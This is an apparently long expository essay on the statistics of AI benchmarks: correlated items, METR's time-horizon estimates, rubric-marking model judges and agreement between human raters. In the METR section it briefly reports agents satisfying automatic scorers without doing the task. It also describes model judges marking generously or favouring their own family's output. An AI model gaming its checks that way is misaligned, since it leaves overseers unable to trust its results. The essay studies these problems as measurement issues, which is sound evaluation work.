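All of this assumed 20 independent items, but seven of the invented suite's planning items are variations on moving goods with too few vehicles. Suppose they are so alike that a system gets either all seven right or none. A system that gets them wrong fails, since it can score at most 13, while one that gets them right needs only 11 of the other 13 to pass. A system with an 80% success rate now passes 40% of the time instead of 21%, without any improvement in its planning. The suite measures that success rate about as precisely as six or seven independent items would.

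Miller's remedy is clustered standard errors. The usual formula adds up how far each item's score lies from the average. The clustered version also compares each pair of items in the same group, and the margin of error grows if their scores tend to be high or low together. Miller found that this made the margin more than three times as large in some popular evaluations, such as those with several questions about one passage. The correction needs a decent number of groups to work well, so it helps little with a suite of 20 items.

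Running the same items again doesn't replace new items either. Suppose a system has its own chance of success on each item, and let B be the variance of these chances between items and W the average variance from run to run on the same item. With n items and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/k) / n.

More runs shrink only W. More items shrink both.

Data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems on software tasks, suggest that B is often the larger part. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on the mixed tasks was about 50%, then six runs each of 20 tasks from this range are about as informative as one run each of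 28. Even unlimited runs of the 20 tasks would be only as informative as one run each of 30. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system tried a task repeatedly, every run had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent given the task's length.

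Repeated runs are still useful, because users want to know whether a system that succeeded today will succeed tomorrow. But reporting only the best run is misleading. If a developer tests an 80% system on three fresh sets of 20 items and publishes the best score, the chance of a published pass is 1 − (1 − 0.206)³, or about 50%. The same problem can arise without bad intent. If ten developers each test an 80% system once, there is a 90% chance that at least one will announce a pass.

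Taking the best attempt on each item has an even larger effect. A system with a 60% chance on every item passes the gate about 0.4% of the time with one attempt per item. With three attempts, and credit if any of them works, its chance on each item rises to 94% and it passes 87% of the time. This can be fair if the system will be used with a program that recognises correct answers, such as a set of software tests. Nobody has such a program for the flooded library. Extra attempts also help only where the results vary, so a system that always gets the same 12 items right and the other eight wrong will still score 12 after a hundred attempts.

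### How METR turns tasks into hours

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, does not use a pass mark. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system has an even chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure matters to claims about AGI because forecasters extrapolate the trend. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, considered it the best benchmark available for predicting very capable AI.

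METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic scorer. Skilled professionals try each task, typically about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Then an AI agent tries it, usually six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = α − β log₂ t.

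P is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The number α rises with the agent's ability, and β sets how much its odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. P is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours cannot reliably do two days' work. Suppose its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 4 to 1 (80%) at 4 hours, 2 to 1 (67%) at 8 hours, 1 to 1 (50%) at 16 hours and 1 to 2 (33%) at 32 hours. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is under ten minutes. The 50% and 80% figures are close to those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours.

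### Five long tasks

The suite behind these figures, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, but only 5 of them take a human 16 hours or longer. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of those tasks would complete all five about 3% of the time. The exact 95% interval for five out of five runs from 48% to 100%, so even a perfect record on METR's longest tasks would not quite rule out a 50% success rate.

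METR also fits the curve to shorter tasks, which helps only as far as the curve has the right shape. METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of more than six. If horizons double every four months, that range spans about eleven months of progress. METR gets its intervals by repeatedly redrawing from the tasks it has and refitting the curve, so they can't fully reflect how the model would do on long tasks that nobody has written. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

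The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He explains that METR needs both tasks that a system can solve and harder ones that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. David Rein of METR wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, was half as long, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Lee still thinks Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, and that's reasonable because the models tried largely the same tasks, but nobody could tell how much better it was.

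With so few informative tasks, the results depend more on choices in the analysis. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

METR also has to choose how to score cheating, since agents sometimes find a way to satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task. It searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the ones it flags. Suppose an agent honestly completes two long tasks, fails one and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 67% if METR leaves those runs out. The agent's horizon would be below the length of these tasks at the first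 rate and above it at the other two. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating, and didn't regard them as robust.

### Errors that more tasks would not remove

The human times rest on small samples too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Witkin considers the group of people who were timed far too small and biased to support the conclusions readers draw. The errors run in both directions. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background of someone who does the job every day. But it also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

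*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post, reanalyses the data with these uncertainties included. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals for the models' horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3.

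METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate this relationship from the data and find that it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task is only slightly harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the new and original curves nearly coincide.

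That could be reassuring about the newest figures, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows how the curve behaves beyond the longest tasks, where it could flatten again or become steeper. They also find that METR's published horizons almost perfectly match an ability score that isn't converted into human time (R² = 0.996). The chart may therefore rank systems well even where its hours can't be taken literally.

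METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the scale. Coding tasks with automatic scorers also provide little evidence about work that needs judgement, and the open-ended tasks address that problem.

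Naam, a critic of the forecasts built on METR's chart, thinks this second problem is much larger. Using OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of the same horizon are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. By an estimate Naam cites, an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, which would leave a gap of three or four times. His OpenAI figure also depends on his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, a narrower confidence interval on METR's suite wouldn't close a gap of this kind.

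### When a small sample is enough

Builders of small suites can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that large effects show up even in small samples. A system with a true rate of 50% passes the 18-of-20 gate about once in 5,000 tries. If last year's system scored 5 out of 20 and this year's scores 18, the exact intervals are 9–49% and 68–99%. These do not overlap, so 20 items are enough to show a change.

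METR's trend is the best example. In Lee's list, the horizon grows from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 1,440. An error of two or three times in any one horizon is small by comparison. When METR re-estimated 14 models on its larger suite, the new values generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, even though single horizons changed a lot. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the line on METR's logarithmic chart shifts but its slope stays the same.

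The reply fails when the error grows with the effect. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true trend is steeper than the chart shows. The reply also doesn't cover small differences within a large trend. The growth since 2019 is beyond serious doubt, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, since it depends on the newest and noisiest estimates.

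Similar items can also make a small improvement look large. A system that scores 11 out of 20 might learn just one thing, how to handle problems with too few vehicles, then gain all seven items that test it and pass with 18. Anyone who reports a large effect also needs to have chosen the comparison in advance, because the best of many small samples often looks impressive.

A claim of AGI usually concerns the top of the scale, where small differences matter. A worker who fails one task in ten is very different from one who fails one in a hundred, yet both will often pass a gate of 18 out of 20. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to see it pass 299 independent items without a failure. For similar reasons, METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and the result would be far more sensitive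 to broken tasks, since a perfect agent scores 98% if two tasks in a hundred are impossible.

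## Rubrics marked by a model: ResearchRubrics and later tests of judges

The calculations for the 18-of-20 gate assumed that every answer was marked correctly. A language model marks the open-ended half of the invented suite, and adding items doesn't correct its mistakes. Luck tends to even out as a suite grows, but a model that scores bad answers too highly will do so as much over 2,000 items as over 20.

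### From a report to a percentage

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three "deep research" agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports. The suite has 101 requests, on subjects from business planning to history, and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per request. People wrote all the criteria. One expert drafted a request and its rubric, a second worked through them with the first, and a third made the final changes. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and knew the subjects they chose, but weren't necessarily specialists.

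Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5. Weights of 4 or 5 are for what a report must have, lower positive weights are for what improves it, and negative weights are for errors, such as a false statement or a long digression.

The judge marks one criterion at a time. Its prompt contains the whole report, the criterion, the criterion's category and its weight, with an instruction to rely only on what is explicitly in the report. The judge replies with a verdict of "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", and adds its reasoning, supporting quotations and a list of missing elements. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1, 0.5 or 0 according to the verdict, the score for the report is

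S = (sum of wᵢmᵢ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

A judge that follows these instructions can see whether a claim has a citation, but it can't find out whether the cited source exists.

A judge could mark the plan for the flooded library in the same way. Suppose that finishing in three days and using only one van have weights of 5 each, giving every volunteer a job and including a fallback have 3 each, and moving the wettest books first has 2. The positive weights add up to 18. A sixth criterion, sending the van over the closed bridge, has a weight of −4. The plan meets all the positive criteria except the fallback, for which it earns half credit, but it uses the bridge. It scores (5 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 − 4)/18, or 69%. If the judge gives full credit for the fallback, the score is 78%. If the judge marks the fallback correctly but overlooks the bridge, the score is 92%.

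A plan that nobody could carry out can still score 69%, even when the judge makes no mistakes, because the weights let good points make up for a fatal flaw. Averaging ten abilities in the AGI Score has the same effect.

### How often the judge and the experts agree

Nine experts marked 303 reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of three judges: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured agreement with a statistic called macro F1, which is easiest to explain with an example. Suppose people mark 60 of 100 criteria as satisfied and 40 as not satisfied. The judge agrees on 50 of the 60, but it also marks 14 of the 40 as satisfied. People agree with 50 of its 64 "satisfied" verdicts, so its precision is 78%. It finds 50 of the 60 that people marked as satisfied, so its recall is 83%. F1 combines the two:

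F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This gives 0.81 for "satisfied", and the same calculation gives 0.68 for "not satisfied". Macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.75, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. In this example, a macro F1 of 0.75 corresponds to 24 wrong verdicts out of 100.

The real judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with yes/no marking and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for the grader in HealthBench, OpenAI's suite of health conversations. The two suites have different questions, criteria and human markers, so a gap of a few points doesn't show which has the better judge.

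Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they converted the judge's three-level verdicts to yes/no by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", instead of asking it yes/no questions. This removes any disagreement about whether a criterion was partly met or not met at all, so agreement was likely to go up. Random guessing also does better with two options (about 0.5 if the options are equally common) than with three (about 0.33). Yes/no marking lowered the three agents' scores by six to eight points but didn't change their order.

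The wording of the criteria had a large effect on agreement. Adding short examples to a criterion raised agreement under yes/no marking by one to three points. But when a language model rewrote the criteria in more detail, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing. The rewriting prompt asked for about 100 words per criterion and told the model to add any missing information, so a rewritten criterion could include requirements that its human author hadn't set. A builder who uses one model to write the rubric and another to apply it should therefore check both steps.

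### Long records and partly met criteria

Newer judges do better on cleaner data. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a test called RuVerBench, described in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*. It contains 2,458 pairs of an AI output and a criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, including some for requests in ResearchRubrics, and 843 concern the work of coding agents. For coding, the judge reads a record of the agent's messages, commands and results. These records average 49,400 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 7,100 for a research report. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair, and the researchers rechecked every disagreement.

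The test measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. On research reports, the best of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and the two groups of people averaged 94.5%. On coding, the best judge was GPT-5.4 with 89.4%, and the people averaged 90.5%. The judges' results are impressive because the final labels came partly from those same people, which favours the people in the comparison.

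However, these results apply only to criteria that are fairly easy to check. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on information outside the output. They would probably have removed a criterion like the AGI Score's requirement that speech sound "natural and not robotic". Judges also varied a lot, with the weakest at 52% on research reports and 62% on coding.

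Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of mistake when leading models acted as judges. Some judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, and some added requirements that weren't in the rubric. In one case, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant refused, explaining that a hidden rule forbade it. The criterion was that the assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The judge passed it for keeping the key secret, even though its explanation had revealed one of those instructions.

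*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a suite that tests which values AI agents favour when two conflict, provides more evidence that model judges mark generously. Three psychologists marked 100 records of agents at work without seeing the judge's scores, giving each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The psychologists' score was identical to the judge's on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Where the scores differed, the psychologists most often gave 1, for partial success, and the judge gave the full 2. The psychologists had been told to choose the lower score when in doubt, which may explain some of the gap.

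An 8% error rate would do little harm if the errors went equally in both directions, because many would cancel out in the total. Errors that mostly favour the system raise its total instead. They matter most near the pass mark, where many answers meet most but not all of the criteria.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 mark the same 30 answers five times in *SWE Atlas*, a suite of 284 software engineering tasks. All five verdicts matched on 99.2% of 510 criteria, which is excellent reliability but isn't evidence of accuracy.

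That comes from a separate comparison with people on 200 verdicts, in which Opus 4.5 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.94. Both are high, but lower than the 0.98 and 0.99 it had when compared with itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people somewhat less, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.78. Raghavendra and colleagues then sensibly used Opus 4.5 for all their results, but its lead on 200 verdicts may be partly luck, so its agreement with people on new answers could be slightly lower.

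Repeated marking can remove errors that vary from run to run. Peng and colleagues had a judge mark each criterion several times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy improved mostly within the first three to five votes and hardly changed after that, because more votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. A panel of different models might do better. Among three leading judges, errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, so one judge will often be right where another is wrong.

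The prompt also affects accuracy. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised one weaker judge's accuracy on coding by 11.8 points, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. Asking for several verdicts at once saves money, but on coding every judge tested became less accurate when it marked four or five criteria together, often by more than ten points. Saying that a suite is "marked by a language model" therefore doesn't fully describe how it is marked. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to use a fixed version of the judge and to compare only scores from that version.

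### Length, position and self-preference

In ResearchRubrics, longer reports tended to score higher. The correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for the agents from Google and OpenAI, and weaker for Perplexity's, which wrote the shortest reports. At 0.28, length accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. Sharma and colleagues note that longer reports may deserve higher scores because they have room to meet more criteria, or the judge may give higher scores for length itself. They say that testing this would require varying the length while keeping the information the same.

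Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. It is mainly a problem when a judge compares two answers side by side, which marking each answer separately avoids. Order could still matter when a judge marks many criteria in one call, or when the decisive evidence is in the middle of a long record. Accuracy fell when judges marked in batches, but that doesn't show whether order was the cause.

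Self-preference is a tendency to favour text from the same model or a related one. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists it with order effects among the known faults of model judges. The recent agreement studies provide little evidence of its size. In SWE Atlas, the answers marked by both people and judges came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so Opus 4.5 marked some of its own answers. But the published figures combine the two sets of answers, so they can't show whether it favoured its own. In the main results, which were judged by a Claude model, GPT-5.4 finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. That is evidence against an overwhelming bias, but it doesn't rule out one of a few points.

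RuVerBench provides some indirect evidence on whether judges favor answers from their own model family. Peng and colleagues ranked the 18 judges separately on coding records from each of four models. Correlations between pairs of rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, so the best judges were mostly, but not entirely, the same whichever model had done the work. A direct test would compare how often a judge accepts bad answers from its own family and from others, using the same human labels for both.

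### The case for narrow yes/no criteria

Defenders of model judges say that much of the trouble with them comes from vague questions. The answer to "Is this a good plan?" depends on what "good" means, but anyone can check the answer to "Does the plan use only one van?" Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the agreement between their judges to criteria that each test one thing and need no outside context. Three experts also reviewed every task, and the team dropped any criterion that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

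Other recent suites support the claim. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a phone for a particular user, compared its judge with people on 100 records and found 95.7% agreement on single criteria. The judge in *PAST-Bench* (2026) gives graded scores to open-ended work. On 48 samples, two people's scores were within 0.25 of each other 97.9% of the time, but the judge's score was within 0.25 of their average only 68.8% of the time. The tasks and judges differ, so the comparison isn't a clean test of narrow criteria, but the human results show that people could agree on the graded scores.

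Some agreement figures overstate how well a judge agrees with people. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between its judge and people, but it counts ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, and those are the cases where a judge is most likely to need correcting.

The main evidence on the other side is the RAND study, in which Dev and colleagues compared five ways of having a model mark open-ended answers. They used persuasive essays, two sets of biology tasks and a set of attempts to obtain harmful content. The simplest method, which gave the judge a single rubric, did best. Compared with the study's baseline graders, it reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale. The other methods had a model refine the rubric, used a list of items, split the rubric into separate criteria, or used software to optimise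 the prompt. Splitting the rubric consistently did worse than simpler approaches.

Both results can hold because the studies measured different things. In SWE Atlas, the judge had to reproduce people's verdicts on criteria written by experts, while in the RAND study it had to reproduce an expert's overall score, and an expert who gives an essay 4 out of 5 may not be adding up scores for its parts. The source of the criteria may also matter. Dev and colleagues include a prompt for generating criteria in their appendices, and machine-written detail also did badly in ResearchRubrics. Narrow criteria seem to make verdicts easier to reproduce, but the sum of those verdicts can still differ from an expert's overall judgment.

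The single-rubric judge also matched or beat non-expert people in several cases, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human comparison was a small pilot, and Dev and colleagues advise builders to check their judges against experts in the field before relying on the judges.

Narrow criteria create another problem when an answer must meet all of them, as SWE Atlas requires for its essential criteria. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. An answer that meets all ten of a task's criteria then passes only 82% of the time. If the judge also wrongly accepts 30% of unmet criteria, an answer that fails exactly one of the ten passes 25% of the time. Real errors may change fewer results, because an answer that misses five criteria still fails if the judge wrongly accepts one or two of them. In *iPrefBench*, agreement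 on whether the whole task succeeded was 97.0%, slightly higher than agreement on single criteria.

### What a generous judge does to the gate

Suppose that a judge decides whether each answer in the invented suite is right, and that it accepts 98% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Its balanced accuracy is 84%, about the same as that of the fourth-best judge on RuVerBench's coding records. (The split between the two kinds of error is invented.) For a system with a true success rate of 80%, the rate after marking is

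0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.844.

An increase of 4.4 points sounds harmless, but it raises the chance of passing the 18-of-20 gate from about 21% to 38%.

| True success rate | Average rate after marking | Passes 18 of 20, perfect marker | Passes 18 of 20, this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.0% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 80% | 84.4% | 21% | 38% |
| 90% | 91.2% | 68% | 74% |
| 95% | 94.6% | 92% | 91% |
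| 99% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 98% |

The judge raises the scores of weak systems most because they produce more bad answers for it to accept. Systems with true scores above about 94% lose slightly, because they produce few bad answers and the judge still rejects 2% of their good ones. Marking shrinks the true difference between the 50% and 80% systems from 30 points to about 20.

A longer test doesn't help here. With enough items, the 80% system's score settles at 84.4%, so it would eventually pass an 83% mark every time. A system with a true rate of 90% would still score higher, so the same judge could be good enough for ranking systems but too lenient for deciding whether one has passed.

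*ProactBench* (2026) describes its judge as accurate enough to compare average pass rates, but not as interchangeable with people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between human and machine ratings of 300 single answers ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78, but agreement on deference remained poor. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't be enough to justify using a judge with a pass mark, because a judge that scored every system ten points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

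### Correcting the score

If the judge's error rates are known, a builder can work backwards from the marked score. Let q be the share of answers the judge accepts, a the share of good answers it accepts, b the share of bad answers it accepts, and p the true success rate. Then q = ap + b(1 − p), and so

p = (q − b) / (a − b).

In the example, (0.844 − 0.30)/(0.98 − 0.30) gives 0.80, the correct value. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test.

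The correction also magnifies the sampling error in q, because it divides by a − b. Here a − b is 0.68, so the margin of error becomes about one and a half times as wide. In a small suite, the correction can produce an impossible result, such as a success rate of 103% for a system that gets 20 out of 20 from this judge.

A bigger weakness is that the builder has to estimate b from answers that people have marked as bad. If the judge accepted six of 20 such answers, the estimate would be 30%, but the exact 95% interval would run from about 12% to 54%. With an observed score of 84.4%, the corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 69% to 84%, even if a and q are exactly right. This 15-point range is wider than the 4.4-point error the correction was meant to remove.

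More bad answers would narrow the interval, but good systems produce few of them. Estimating b to within five percentage points takes about 320 bad answers. If the system is right 80% of the time, experts would have to mark about 1,600 answers to find that many, which takes 400 hours at fifteen minutes each. Even to find 20 bad answers, they would have to mark about 100, which is the whole open-ended half of the invented suite. The builder could then use the experts' marks instead of the judge's.

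The judge's old error rates may not apply to a new system. Bad answers from a stronger system may be more polished and harder to reject. If b, the share of bad answers the judge accepts, is 50% for the new system and the system's true success rate is 80%, the judge will accept 88.4% of its answers. Correcting for errors with the old b of 30% gives an estimated success rate of 86%, not 80%.

### What human review can repair

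The builder can also use human marks in a simpler way, without estimating a and b separately. Experts mark a random sample of the system's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The builder subtracts the judge's average mark on that sample from the experts' average, then adds the difference to the judge's score over all the answers to correct the score for that system.

This can save a lot of work in a large suite. If experts marked a sample of 100 answers from the 80% system and the invented judge marked thousands more, the margin would be about 5 points either way, compared with about 8 points from the experts' marks alone. The sample must come from all the answers. If reviewers check only answers where the judge reported low confidence, they will miss the mistakes it made with high confidence, and the average difference will be wrong for the suite as a whole.

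Correcting the average doesn't correct individual verdicts. Reviewers who check one answer in ten can estimate that about 6% of all answers were bad ones the judge accepted, but they can't identify the bad ones they didn't check. This matters if results are published for each item, or if one dangerous answer should fail the system whatever its total score.

Reviewers could instead check every answer that the judge accepts. If they made no mistakes, this would remove all the wrong acceptances and cut the 80% system's chance of passing the gate from 38% to 16%. That is slightly below the 21% expected with perfect marking, because nobody would recheck the few good answers that the judge rejects. But the judge accepts about 84% of the answers, so the reviewers would avoid only about a sixth of the marking.

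The quality of human review also depends on the reviewers and the rubric. Experts disagree, so some apparent errors by the judge are matters of opinion. A reviewer who applies the library item's original rubric will miss the closed bridge, as the judge does, unless her instructions allow her to reject an answer for a reason the rubric doesn't mention.

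## Do raters agree on who passes? GDPval and AgentStripes

Checking a model judge against experts works only if the experts agree. If two experts mark the same plan for the flooded library and only one passes it, the judge's mark will contradict one of them. Researchers therefore report how often raters agree, but the common statistics can give very different impressions of the level of agreement in the same set of marks.

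### One set of marks, five measures of agreement

Suppose two experts each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 90 and both fail 2, so they agree on 92% of the answers. They disagree on the other 8, with each expert failing 4 that the other passes.

Some of that agreement could be luck. Each expert passes 94 answers, so if they gave out their marks at random in those proportions, they would both pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the answers and both fail 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. That makes 88.72% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the raters close. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

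κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29.

A kappa of 0.29 seems harsh for two people who agree on 92 answers out of 100. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, with a different estimate of chance. It assumes that raters guess only on some answers, and that few answers invite guessing when nearly all the marks are the same. If π is the average share of passes, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), which is 11.28% here, and

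AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91.

Agreement on failures leaves out the 90 easy answers that both experts pass. Each expert fails 6 answers, and both fail the same 2, so when one expert fails an answer, the other also fails it only one time in three.

This last figure matters most for a gate, because a gate is meant to stop systems that fall short. Suppose a system's 20 answers come from a source with the same proportions as these 100. The system would fail the 18-of-20 gate about 11.5% of the time under each expert's marks. But when it failed under one expert's marks, it would also fail under the other's only about one time in four. The verdict on a borderline system would depend mostly on which expert the builders had hired, and a reader couldn't tell this from the 92% agreement or the AC1 of 0.91.

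Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than kappa. It compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement Dₑ that would result from shuffling all the marks among the answers:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

It works with any number of raters, even when some marks are missing. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a 0 against a 3 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. With two raters and pass-or-fail marks, it gives nearly the same result as kappa (0.29 in this example), so it is just as sensitive to nearly uniform marks.

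### Professionals compare their own kind of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can produce work as good as that of experienced professionals, so it is relevant to definitions of AGI that involve replacing people in productive work. OpenAI built the suite, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. The published results come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The median task in this subset takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100.

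GDPval compares each model's work with a professional's instead of applying a pass mark. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and any reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts per task from each model and had three people grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person about a working year at over an hour each.

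The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. (The paper also says that models did so in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure.)

The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who noticed these habits could guess which work came from a machine, and the grader's feelings about AI could then affect the ranking.

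To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two scores is 1 minus the difference between them, so a tie and a win have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and an automated grader based on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader's figure as only 5% below the human one.

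The relative gap between the experts and the automated grader is larger after subtracting chance agreement. Two raters with the same marking habits would agree at least 50% of the time by chance. The experts are 20.8 points above that level and the grader is 15.7 points above it, so the grader has at most about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, and less if chance agreement is higher than 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable because their scores are ordered, but alpha has a version for ordered scores.

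Chance also complicates the finding that agreement was highest for the weakest models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time. If two graders each preferred its work in a random 12.5% of comparisons and never declared a tie, they would agree 78% of the time by chance alone. High agreement on a weak model may therefore show only that nearly everyone rejects its work. Agreement was lower for strong models, where the verdict is more often in doubt.

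The automated grader also agreed less well with experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. The 65.7% agreement figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't mark or was less likely to mark reliably, for example because they required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend relying mainly on human experts for grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *GDPval* describes the automated grading service but mentions no improvement in agreement.

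In a separate check, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to judge how bad GPT-5's work was in comparisons it had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. The experts rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker in most of the rest. Adding the 23% to GPT-5's score would be wrong because nobody rechecked the comparisons it had won, and a second expert would probably have reversed some of those too.

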